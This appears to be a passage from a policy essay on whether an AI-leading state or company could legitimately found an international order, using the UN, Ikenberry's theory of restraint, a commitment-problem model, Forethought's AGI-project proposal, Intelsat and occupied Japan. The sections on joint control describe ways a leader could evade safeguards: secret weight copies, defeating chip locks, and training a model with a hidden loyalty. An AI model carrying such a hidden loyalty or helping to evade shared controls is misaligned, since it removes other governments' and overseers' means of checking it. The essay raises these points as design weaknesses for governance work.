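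In 1945 a signature was fairly good evidence of consent, at least from a government that represented its people. Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002 and did very well, so states did not have to join to survive. Amodei's coalition aims to make staying outside less and less attractive, so joining it would be weaker evidence of consent. A founder that wanted convincing signatures would guarantee outsiders their safety and a share of the new medicines before asking them to sign.

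Other states would mostly lose the ability to check the order by withholding consent. After 1945, UN members could limit the organization by withholding troops or money. An AI leader that needed neither from abroad could keep running the order after every other state had withdrawn. Its own legislature, officials and voters might still restrain it, and nuclear-armed states could resist conquest, but most other countries would have no comparable way to resist.

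A defender of the leader might reply that some rules should not wait for consent. If one laboratory could release a disease that killed millions of people abroad, other states should not do nothing just because its government refused inspections. The Security Council acted on similar reasoning in 2004, when its resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, although most states had no vote on it.

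That reply does not seem to depend on 1945, and it justifies less than a founder might hope. It could support inspecting a laboratory in a country that had refused, but the inspecting state would need a separate argument for giving itself a permanent office or deciding unrelated matters.

### Companies as founders

A company's directors can accept obligations for the company, and its shareholders can vote on some of those obligations, but neither group can consent for the public. The companies in the White House accord, for example, could make promises only about their own conduct.

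Forethought expects that a private company's AGI would by default follow either the company's chief executive or its corporate governance. Even if corporate governance worked as intended, the largest shareholders would hold the power, and they are probably a small fraction of society. If it failed, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Governments can fail in these ways too, but a democratic government at least has to face voters.

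The hundreds of millions of people who accept an AI company's terms of service are buying help with their work, and have not agreed to let the company write laws for their country. People who never use the product have agreed to nothing. As AI becomes harder to do without, users' consent will also become less voluntary, like that of Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

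Companies cannot make treaties in their own right either. In 1933 Iran signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed Anglo-Iranian. After Iran nationalized the industry in 1951, Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice and argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The court ruled in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Such contracts can bind both sides and sometimes lead to large awards of compensation, but they cannot create an organization with authority over other states.

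*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) compares the power of today's technology companies with that of the East India Company, which had its own army. The East India Company also signed treaties. In 1765, the Mughal emperor, whose forces it had defeated, granted it the right to collect taxes from more than 20 million people in eastern India. He agreed under duress and without the taxpayers' consent. The company could act this way because the English Crown had given it powers to trade, fight and negotiate. Parliament began regulating it closely in 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

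A modern government could intervene sooner, and often without taking over the company. If an American company promised another country access to its best model, the US government could forbid the export, and the other country would have no treaty to invoke.

Even if a home government controlled its AI companies, other countries would still not have consented to be ruled by them. American voters can authorize their government to regulate American companies, but they cannot authorize the government or the companies to rule Brazilians. Chesterman makes a related complaint about Maas's book on AI governance, which uses "we" more than 400 times without establishing who has the power to act or why they would use it for everyone.

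Companies could still help found an order if governments gave their consent. In 1863 five citizens of Geneva formed the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross and began promoting rules for the care of wounded soldiers. The Swiss government called a diplomatic conference the next year, and twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention. AI companies could likewise draft safety standards and offer their technical knowledge, leaving governments to amend, ratify or reject the drafts. Governments would have to examine these drafts more sceptically than the Geneva committee's, because the companies would be writing rules for their own products.

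## Whether a leader's promises can bind it as its power grows

States that give up leverage in return for a promise need a reason to think the promise will last. After 1945 the United States was far stronger than its allies, yet it accepted some limits on how it used its strength. The best-known explanation of such restraint assumes that a dominant state expects to become weaker, but an AI leader would probably expect its power to grow.

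### Why a dominant state might accept limits

In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) writes that a state that has just won a major war can dominate other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build a lasting order that they willingly support. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, a strategy Ikenberry calls strategic restraint.

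The dominant state shows restraint by accepting rules and institutions that limit what it can gain from its strength. Ikenberry compares these limits to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result because the constitution forbids the winners from using the army or the tax authorities to destroy their opponents. No police force enforces such limits between states, so he claims only that an international order can come closer to a constitution than most theories allow.

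Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, gives two reasons why a dominant state might want to bind itself to rules. First, if it expects to decline, it can use its temporary advantage to set up rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. This makes sense only if institutions tend to outlast the power that created them. Second, rules make compliance easier to secure. A state that rules by threats and rewards has to keep supplying them, but it needs fewer of both if other states regard the order as their own.

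Weaker states could refuse a deal and wait until they were strong enough to bargain for more. Ikenberry thinks they usually prefer to accept, because a country rebuilding after a war needs gains now, while the dominant state can give up present gains for later ones. A deal also lets weaker states spend less on preparing for domination or abandonment.

Foreign governments still have to believe that the leader will restrain itself. If it is a democracy, they can follow its debates and lobby its officials, which gives them some warning of policy changes and some chance to prevent them. Alliances and economic bodies add joint procedures that are awkward to leave. Ikenberry finds only traces of such an order in 1815, when Britain led but had to deal with rulers such as the Russian tsar, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric. He thinks a bargain was possible in 1919, and blames its failure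 largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on poor use of American power.

### How far the United States restrained itself

The 1945 settlement is Ikenberry's best case. George Kennan of the State Department wrote in 1948 that the United States had about half the world's wealth and 6.3% of its people. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. The United States wanted open world trade, but Britain and the continental Europeans feared a depression and wanted more protection, and the Americans moved a long way towards their position. Kennan wanted the Europeans to take responsibility for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme.

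The Americans applied pressure too. Their 1946 loan required Britain to make sterling freely convertible into dollars, which Britain managed for only a few weeks in 1947. Nostalgic accounts of the postwar order leave out its violence and coercion, according to a critique from the Cato Institute.

Most of the postwar evidence that a dominant founder will restrain itself comes from alliances and trade institutions that the United States shared with friendly states, not from the UN Charter. Because of the veto, the Charter restrained the United States much less than it restrained ordinary members.

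In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that even those institutions really limited American power. He argued that an institution controlled by strong states can bind only weak ones, and that an institution strong states do not control cannot bind the strong. He thought America's allies stayed because they trusted its intentions. The United States did act alone when it cared enough. In 1956 it pressed Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt, and in 1971 President Nixon announced his opening to China without consulting Japan.

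Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Randall Schweller continued the argument the next year in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Jervis agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a great power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thought that institutions could change what leaders wanted and were able to do long before that point. Officials get used to working together, and interest groups form around the arrangement. Germany has no nuclear weapons today partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Nau replied that Ikenberry's own account makes restraint depend on how unequal the states are and whether they are democracies, so institutions are not its main cause.

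The Soviet threat provides a simpler explanation. The United States needed allies against the Soviet Union, and the allies feared Soviet power more than American power, so both had reason to cooperate whatever the institutions did. Ikenberry concedes in *After Victory* that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to judge, and he treats the years after it as a better test. Ikenberry (2001) points out in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* that the American economy grew faster than those of Europe and Japan in the 1990s, yet no coalition formed against the United States, and its main alliances survived.

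This is good evidence that the order could survive without a Soviet threat, but weaker evidence of American restraint. By 2001 the United States was backing out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court, and Ikenberry observed that it could do so with fewer consequences than its partners would face. It kept its main alliances but was reluctant to accept new limits, and in December 2001 it gave notice that it would leave the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry revisited his argument after the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

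### A leader that expects to gain

Ikenberry's own theory predicts less restraint from a leader that expects to stay dominant. He writes that if a leading state foresees no decline, its incentive to conserve its power "will disappear". During an intelligence explosion, an AI leader might expect to be much stronger in a year and stronger still in two. It would have little reason to accept limits now as protection against a weakness it did not expect.

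An AI leader would also have less financial reason to seek willing obedience. In Ikenberry's account, a dominant state saves money when others obey willingly, because watching and punishing them is expensive. AI could do much of the watching, and perhaps some of the punishing, at low cost. Open politics would still make an American promise more believable than a dictator's, but that advantage would shrink if the important decisions happened inside a secret project and too fast for foreign diplomats to follow.

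A country's leaders may nevertheless expect to lose power even if the country does not. An American president can be elected only twice, and either party may lose the next election. Politicians who fear what their successors could do with advanced AI have a reason to accept limits that will bind those successors too. This may be the best remaining version of Ikenberry's argument, but it gives politicians more reason to protect their own citizens than to protect foreigners, whom neither party needs to fear.

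### The commitment problem in numbers

A commitment problem arises when both sides know that one will later be strong enough to break its promise. James Fearon described how this can cause war in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War is costly, so both sides would normally do better with a settlement that reflected who would probably win. But a state whose relative power is declining may fight anyway, because it expects its rival to demand more later and no authority can hold the rival to today's terms. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell showed that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power makes promises fail.

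Suppose an AI leader and the other states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 next year. If the others force a confrontation today, they have a 0.8 chance of winning both prizes, so confronting the leader now is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to them, minus what they lose in the confrontation. If they wait, their chance of winning next year falls to 0.05.

The leader can offer them the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Next year it will have no reason to give them more than 0.05, because that is the most they could expect to win by force. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.05 to them. They will prefer confrontation if

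1.6 − cost > 1.05,

which is true whenever the cost is below 0.55. No promise by the leader can prevent the confrontation unless it costs them more than that.

The confrontation is wasteful even for the side that starts it. Suppose each side loses 0.2 by it. The others then expect 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the leader expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Both would be better off by 0.2 if they instead divided the two prizes so that the others got 1.6 in total and the leader got 0.4. But that deal would require the leader to hand over at least 0.6 next year, when the others could take only 0.05 by force. Even if the leader were sincere today, the others would still have to consider whether it, or its next government, would keep the promise then.

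The problem shrinks if the others lose less of their power:

| Others' chance of winning next year | Most that peace can be worth to them | Cost needed to prevent confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | more than 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | more than 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | more than 0.1 |
| 0.6 or higher | 1.6 or higher | none |

The result also depends on what a confrontation can achieve. If it settled only today's division and the leader kept growing, it would be worth at most 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and the others would accept the deal. An attack that only delayed an AI project by a few weeks might be like this. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed 0.55 on any reasonable scale, so governments would probably not start one over a fear about the distant future. Cutting off chipmaking equipment would lead to much smaller losses, but it would also be less likely to succeed.

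Peace in this example need not be fair. If the others had only a 0.3 chance today, a confrontation would be worth at most 0.6 to them, and the leader could keep the peace with a fairly small offer. They would avoid a fight because they were already weak, and would have no more reason to trust the leader.

### Forethought's replies to the objection

In its proposal for a convention during a one-month American pause, Forethought considers the objection that the resulting treaties would have no force because the United States would soon hold all the power. Forethought replies that the United States might choose to follow the treaties even if nobody could make it, and that the negotiators could agree on ways to keep the treaties enforceable, such as requiring that an international collaboration carry out all further AI development.

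The United States might keep its word. Governments often obey rules that nobody enforces, and American courts, officials and voters might insist that theirs do so. Jervis's argument about habits supports this possibility, since the United States would start with decades of experience working with allies. But new habits take years to form, and the convention would last a month, with an intelligence explosion perhaps only months away. Other states would be giving up threats that still worked in the hope that future American governments would be trustworthy. A close ally might accept that, but it is hard to imagine China doing so.

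An international collaboration would be a better answer, because it could change who holds the power and not just what the United States has promised. But a treaty that only obliged the United States to join a collaboration later would add one more promise that it could break. Breaking the promise would be harder if other governments already controlled part of the computing when the explosion began.

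The convention's timing creates a further difficulty, because Forethought wants to hold it while other states' threats still have force. In the numerical example, their chance of winning is high at that point and about to fall, so that is also when they have the most reason to act. An official announcement that the explosion was about to begin would remind them of this. Forethought expects them to gain more from the convention than from aggression, but that is true only if they expect the gains to last.

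Forethought also mentions an alternative that it regards as compatible with the convention, which is to keep any country from getting far ahead, for instance by spreading the AI supply chain around the world. The example suggests that the convention may succeed only if this is done, since a smaller shift in power makes every later promise easier to believe.

### Agreeing before the lead is decisive

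Binding a leader requires either keeping other states from losing so much power or giving them something early that the leader cannot take back. An early agreement could do either, because the leader would still need other countries' cooperation and have reason to offer better terms.

A reader commenting on Forethought's proposal pointed out that some countries could make large concessions because they thought they would never have to honour them. Leaders who did not expect an intelligence explosion might sign generous terms and then be shocked by what they had given away.

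Once the leader is dominant, only its own laws, its conscience and its concern for its reputation hold it to a promise it signed earlier. Reputation matters less to a state that no longer needs future agreements. Other states would be better protected if they had data centres on their own territory and a working knowledge of the technology. The leader could still seize or destroy those data centres, but only by attacking another country.

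### Joint control of computing and model weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete plan for joint control. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least two thirds of the members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

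The United States would then need five other governments to unlock the model. It could get around this if it had kept a secret copy. It could also try to copy the weights while the model was running, since ordinary chips need the weights in readable form and half of the chips would be on American soil. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

A shutdown switch that any one government could use would let a country such as New Zealand stop the whole project over a trade dispute. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six governments would have to withhold their messages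 to stop the data centres.

A dominant leader would have to remove the locks or replace the locked chips. If that took two years, the other states would have up to two years to respond, provided they noticed. The leader's AI might shorten that time considerably by finding flaws in the locks or designing replacement chips. The other governments would also have to be willing to use the switch. If their hospitals and power grids relied on the project's AI, they would hesitate to turn it off over a minor breach, so the leader could break the agreement in small steps.

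Even with these weaknesses, joint control addresses the commitment problem more directly than a written promise does. For instance, if it raised the others' chance of winning next year from 0.05 to 0.3, losses of only a little over 0.3, instead of 0.55, would be enough to keep them from starting a confrontation. Joint control also has to be in place before the leader can do without the other members, and the leader has to agree to it.

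### Investors inside the leader's country

Bostrom's proposal relies partly on creating divided interests within the leading country. Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. In his illustration, no single foreign country could own more than about 20%. Bostrom worries that the host government would be tempted to seize a company that became enormously valuable or essential to national security. If politically influential Americans also owned shares, they would have a reason to oppose this.

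Companies can also keep data centres and model weights abroad, so that their home government could not seize everything, and governments can pledge in treaties to respect the companies' property. These measures offer some protection while courts and wealthy citizens can resist the government. But property law protects foreigners weakly in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had good reasons, but any government that held shares in an American AI company would remember the freeze. Shareholding would also protect the owners' money better than it would protect their countries from the company's technology.

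### AI systems trained to obey shared rules

The AI systems could be part of the safeguard. Under Forethought's plan, members would jointly set limits on the model specification, the document that describes how the AI should behave. These limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A leader would find it hard to break a treaty if AI systems did most of the work of soldiers, engineers and officials, and all refused to help.

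The leader could respond by retraining the AI. That would require the weights and a lot of computing power, so rules inside the AI are safer when other states share control of both. The leader could also secretly train a second model that obeyed it alone, or build a hidden loyalty into the first. Researchers cannot yet reliably rule out such a loyalty by examining a finished model, so the other members would need to watch the training.

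Someone also has to decide what unclear rules mean. In the default case Forethought describes, the project's governing board has the final say. An AI that obeyed the board would be no safeguard against a leader that controlled the board. Making the AI obey a fixed text instead, regardless of the board, would make it harder for the leader to misuse, but also harder for everyone to correct if the text contained a mistake.

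### Inspection

Inspection gives other states warning that the leader is breaking its word. Forethought's draft treaty requires members to get the project's approval before using more than 10^27 calculations to train a model, a limit that the project could change later. Members would also have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving such a model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

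A dominant leader could expel the inspectors or hide a data centre from them. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had nearly four years of warning and did not stop it, even though North Korea was poor and depended heavily on China. They might have only months of warning before an AI leader's lead became decisive, and that leader would be far harder to pressure.

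Inspection is therefore most useful while other states can still respond, or when they hold a switch they can use as soon as the inspectors object. It also helps a leader that intends to keep its promise show others that it is doing so. In the numerical example, however, the others fear what the leader will do next year, and an inspector can report only what the leader has done so far.

### Weighted votes

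Forethought would give the United States 52% of the project's shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for countries that follow the project's basic rules, whether or not they join, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

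Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The only voting rule still restraining it on major decisions would be the requirement that other founders agree, and Forethought's draft treaty text omits that requirement. The draft also counts treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States might be able to rewrite the treaty by itself. This gap would be easy to fix, and Forethought says that its specifics are almost certainly wrong in places.

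If the United States had a model's weights and the chips to run it, even well-drafted voting rules would not stop it from deploying the model after losing the vote. Forethought's plan gives the founders' agreement practical force by also requiring two thirds of the same governments to consent before anyone can decrypt the weights.

### Interim terms and a date to renegotiate

Forethought would make its treaty temporary, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. It took the idea of interim terms from Intelsat, an international satellite organization. People will probably understand a world with AGI much better once they live in it, and a temporary treaty would not lock in early mistakes the way the Charter locked in the permanent seats.

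A renegotiation date helps whichever side expects to be stronger by then. Five years after AGI, an intelligence explosion might well be over, and a leader that gained a decisive advantage could ask for far better terms than it accepted at the start. In the numerical example, the other states would be renegotiating with a 0.05 chance of winning anything by force.

The other governments would be better protected if the talks came earlier, or if the leader lost something by failing to agree. The treaty could, for instance, keep the original limits in force until everyone accepted new ones, or let the licences for the largest data centres expire. A dominant leader could ignore an expired licence, so the other governments would still need a way to shut down the data centres.

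## Intelsat and occupied Japan: orders founded by one dominant power

In 1964 the United States led the creation of Intelsat, a consortium of countries that owned and ran communications satellites, when no other Western country could have built such a system. In 1946 American occupation staff wrote a constitution for Japan, a country they controlled completely. The United States had no equal in either case and was far more dominant than it had been at San Francisco. Both orders still won wide acceptance, so a founding can work without all the conditions of 1945.

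### The bargain of 1964

The American government wanted a satellite system for political reasons. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. The United States was behind overall but ahead in communications satellites. A global network would also carry American culture to developing countries, which AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had little commercial reason to serve. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a system with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

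Comsat wanted to negotiate with European governments one at a time. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that the governments would not agree to this and were irritated with the company. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so most of their bargaining power came from negotiating together. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

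Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Comsat, which represented the United States, had 61%. (Forethought's figure of 60.1% is probably a slip.) Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Japan 2%. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, so they could not push Comsat's share below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

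Comsat managed the system and could decide ordinary matters alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of Comsat's. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed the support of at least one European country. If the members still disagreed after sixty days, however, 8.5 extra votes were enough for some of the most urgent decisions, so the Europeans could delay these but not stop them.

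In return, the others got a promise that the terms were temporary. The members had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The new terms had to give every member a chance to help set general policy. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. A clause that kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them helped the Americans.

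### How far American control fell

The United States entered the 1969 talks hoping to change little. A government briefing, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present". By then Intelsat had 69 members, and most of them wanted it to stop being an American organization. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the 27 months of talks, described the negotiations in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). The breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises. Both countries had been part of the American counterweight to Europe in 1964.

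The final treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), created an assembly in which each state had one vote. A board of governors made most of the working decisions. Governors' votes were weighted by how much each member used the system, but none could cast more than 40% of the total. A decision of substance needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. These rules ended the absolute American veto. The American governor could still block a proposal under the first rule, but the others could pass it under the second unless at least three of them joined the Americans.

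Comsat also lost its position as manager, but only in 1979, after six more years under contract. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) put Comsat's ownership share at 23%, although about half of Intelsat's traffic still began or ended in the United States.

The other members could not have forced this on the United States. The treaty needed acceptance by two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations' annotated reprint, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”*. Comsat held more than half the quotas, so the treaty could not pass without its acceptance.

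Washburn thought Comsat's managers gave way because they saw that the organization had to evolve. They also knew that other countries' use of the system would grow faster than American use, so Comsat's share would fall anyway. James McCormack, Comsat's chairman, was an exception and seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

Other countries also had bargaining power, because a global system needed ground stations on their territory, telephone traffic from their customers, and radio frequencies allotted by an international body in which each country had one vote. They could also build their own satellites. The Americans at first wanted a single system, but the final treaty let members set up regional ones after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations. European telephone ministries later declared that they would not use satellites unless they could have their own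 system, and Intelsat's board approved it.

The Europeans lacked only a rocket. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* (1971) states that they would not give up their own launcher programme unless the United States promised to launch their regional satellites. The State Department planned to limit any such promise. It read the treaty as requiring a regional system's sponsors to persuade two thirds of the assembly that the system would do Intelsat no significant economic harm. Europe went ahead with its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and was later used for most of the world's commercial launches.

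The voting figures overstate how much the United States gave up in these concessions. It had already used its early control to choose the type of satellite it wanted, one that could reach developing countries. In the early 1970s, American companies still received about 92% of Intelsat's spending, while the United States supplied about 52% of its capital.

The United States also supported Intelsat less once it no longer ran it. In October 1983 Intelsat's assembly voted unanimously against a plan by an American company, Orion, to compete with it across the Atlantic, but President Reagan approved competing systems the next year. Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat to privatize, and private investors bought its satellites for $5 billion in 2005 (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown*). The members that depended most on the order had little say in whether it continued. Many developing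 countries feared that they would lose service or that the American government would use its power over the new owner to cut some of them off. The members kept a small treaty organization to guard against this, though Katkin thought the danger remote.

### Intelsat as a model for AGI

Forethought prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for an international AGI project, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. It argues that Intelsat achieved its founders' goals. The system covered the globe in 1969, five years after the agreement, and a Soviet rival remained small. A few allies reached terms quickly by postponing their hardest disagreements. The United States kept primary control through weighted votes, but its allies had real influence over important decisions.

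The United States committed itself to a shared satellite system before other countries had put substantial pressure on it, which is good evidence that a leader may choose partners when it could go ahead alone. In one respect its allies are better placed now. Forethought points out that the United States depends on them for AI chips, whereas it did not depend on foreign technology for satellites. In its later proposal for an AGI project, Forethought suggests that these allies could withhold equipment, or threaten to sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". The Ariane rocket shows that the last threat can be real, but Europe took most of a decade to carry it out.

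A more serious objection is that the American lead in satellites was shrinking and everyone knew it. The United States traded future influence, which it expected to lose anyway, for speed and early control. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to do this if its dominance in AI grows over time. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, argues that international institutions change more readily when they face competition from other institutions, and Intelsat is one of his cases. Regional satellites and undersea cables gave Intelsat's members alternatives. If one project had a monopoly on AGI, as Forethought's proposal intends, its members would have none.

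Military uses are also harder to separate from civilian ones in AGI than in satellites. Armed forces ran their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could share its commercial system without giving away the most sensitive technology. Its members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded rocket inventions, because rockets can also carry warheads. An AGI project would have trouble drawing such a line within a single model. An online reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many members might find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule the idea out. Forethought's answer is to give full access only to a few close allies. That would help with secrecy, but it would leave most of the world as customers with little control over the project.

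The stakes also differ. When the United States lost control of Intelsat, it lost some contracts and influence over telephone circuits, but it still controlled its own security. Losing control of an AGI project might put American security under someone else's control.

### Nine days in February 1946

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, at first left constitutional reform to the Japanese government. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi* published a draft from the government's committee that would have kept sovereignty with the emperor. MacArthur thought the draft hopeless, and on 3 February he told his staff to write a constitution themselves, with a limited role for the emperor, no right to wage war and an end to feudal privileges.

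About two dozen Americans, few of whom knew much about constitutional law, drafted Japan's new constitution between 4 and 12 February. They had studied an earlier draft by a private group of Japanese scholars and journalists, which placed sovereignty in the people and limited the emperor to ceremonial duties.

MacArthur was in a hurry because of his allies. The Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven countries with authority over constitutional reform in Japan, was due to start work on 26 February. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and some members wanted to try the emperor as a war criminal. MacArthur wanted to keep the emperor, and had told Washington in January that prosecuting him might require a million troops indefinitely. Japan had some leverage even in defeat, because the Americans wanted to govern through Japanese officials and bring their own soldiers home.

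On 13 February General Courtney Whitney, the head of the drafting staff, gave the text to Shigeru Yoshida, the foreign minister, and Joji Matsumoto, who had led the government's committee. Whitney told them that accepting it would protect the emperor, and that MacArthur was prepared to put it before the public himself if the cabinet refused. The cabinet gave in and on 6 March published a revised version as its own work. Occupation censors kept the American role out of the press.

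### What the Japanese changed

Japanese officials won several changes to the American draft before its publication, some of them in an all-night session over the translation. They replaced the single legislative chamber with two, removed a clause giving the state ultimate ownership of land, and dropped an explicit guarantee of equal protection for foreigners. The last change shows that local amendments to an imposed text do not always make it more just.

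A new parliament, the Diet, debated the draft from June to October. Socialist members secured a right to "minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living", and the Diet also added compensation for people wrongly detained. Article 9 renounced war, but Hitoshi Ashida, who chaired the lower house's committee, inserted a phrase that later helped governments argue that Japan could have forces for self-defence. The Far Eastern Commission then insisted that all ministers be civilians. The occupation had to approve every change, and the Diet could not have rejected the basic design. The lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8 in August, and it took effect on 3 May 1947.

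### Why the constitution lasted

Voters had elected the lower house on 10 April 1946, about a month after the draft constitution appeared. Women voted for the first time and won 39 seats. The election gave the constitution a much better claim to consent than a cabinet signature would have, but voters could not choose freely between constitutions. The occupation barred many wartime politicians from office, including Ichiro Hatoyama, whose party won the most seats, and it let nobody campaign on the fact that Americans had written the draft. Okinawans, under separate American military rule, could not vote.

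Japanese people seem to have liked much of the new constitution. In a *Mainichi* poll of 2,000 people that May, 85% supported the emperor's new symbolic role and 70% thought the clause renouncing war was necessary. The sample was probably better educated than the country as a whole, and censorship makes any poll from the period doubtful. But Japan had just lost about three million people in the war, and it is easy to see the appeal of a constitution that promised peace, kept the emperor and gave ordinary people new rights.

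The occupation ended in April 1952. Its end cannot explain why people accepted the constitution in 1946, but it made their later acceptance more meaningful, because a government that disliked the text could now try to change it with two thirds of each house and a majority in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, was founded with revision as one of its aims. For decades its opponents held enough seats to stop it, and Japan has never amended the constitution. Since a third of either house can block a change, this does not prove that most people wanted every clause, but it shows that supporters of the text kept defending it long after anyone could force them to.

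After the occupation ended, the United States kept bases in Japan under a separate security treaty and governed Okinawa until 1972. But the constitution that Americans had drafted also helped Japan resist American demands. In 1951, when John Foster Dulles pressed Yoshida, by then prime minister, to build a large army, Yoshida could cite the constitution's ban on maintaining armed forces.

Elections, a departing occupier and a right to amend do not guarantee success. Iraq had all of these after the American invasion of 2003, and voters approved a constitution in 2005, but most Sunni Arabs rejected it and a civil war followed. Japan had a working civil service, a parliament dating from 1890 and an emperor who publicly supported the change. People also remember the occupation of Japan partly because it turned out well.

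### The two cases beside the UN

| | United Nations, 1945 | Intelsat, 1964–73 | Japan, 1946–52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of founders | Five with vetoes, two or three of them able to check one another | One dominant founder, with Europe bargaining as a bloc | One occupier, with Allied governments in the background |
| Grounds for privilege | Wartime role, duty to enforce peace, and being indispensable | Share of use and costs, plus a technological lead | Victory over an aggressor, and no permanent office in the constitution |
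| Leverage of the rest | Votes, ratifications, bases and troops | Ground stations, traffic, frequencies and future rival systems | Cooperation of the emperor and officials |
| Consent | Signature and ratification, with colonies excluded | Voluntary membership on terms that members could renegotiate | Little at first, then elections and freedom to amend |

Others will evidently accept an order even if it did not have several founders who could block one another. But the dominant power's privileges were temporary in both Intelsat and occupied Japan. Comsat gave up its majority within nine years and its management within fifteen, and the occupation of most of Japan lasted less than seven. The permanent members of the Security Council, by contrast, have kept their vetoes for more than eighty years. Intelsat and Japan are therefore precedents for an AI leader founding an order alone, but not for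 keeping its privileges permanently.

Judging by Intelsat, such a leader should tie its votes to something that changes, such as its share of use or costs, and cap them. Even a country with little use for the satellites could join Intelsat, and any member could leave on three months' notice, but leaving an AI order could be much harder.

Japan's example suggests that people may come to accept rules they did not write if they gain from them and can later change them. But it is a poor model for founding a worldwide order. Japan had attacked its neighbours and surrendered, which gave the victors a right to make demands that no AI leader has over Brazil or Kenya. An occupying army can also give up control by going home, but an AI leader that could monitor and disable other countries' computers from its own territory would keep much of its control unless it gave up some of that ability.

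In both cases the United States also had a rival, the Soviet Union. It shared satellites partly to win over countries that might otherwise lean towards the Soviets. As the Cold War deepened, it came to want a strong and friendly Japan more than an obedient one. A founder competing for friends has a self-interested reason to treat them well.

Other countries could also outgrow American dominance. European rockets took over much of the launch market, and by the late 1960s Japan had the largest economy in the non-communist world after the United States. This fits Ikenberry's argument that a leader accepts limits when it expects to decline. As long as the United States has a close rival in China and depends on allies for chips, an AI founding could resemble Intelsat's. But if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would have no rival whose offers it had to beat, and other countries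 could not count on catching up.
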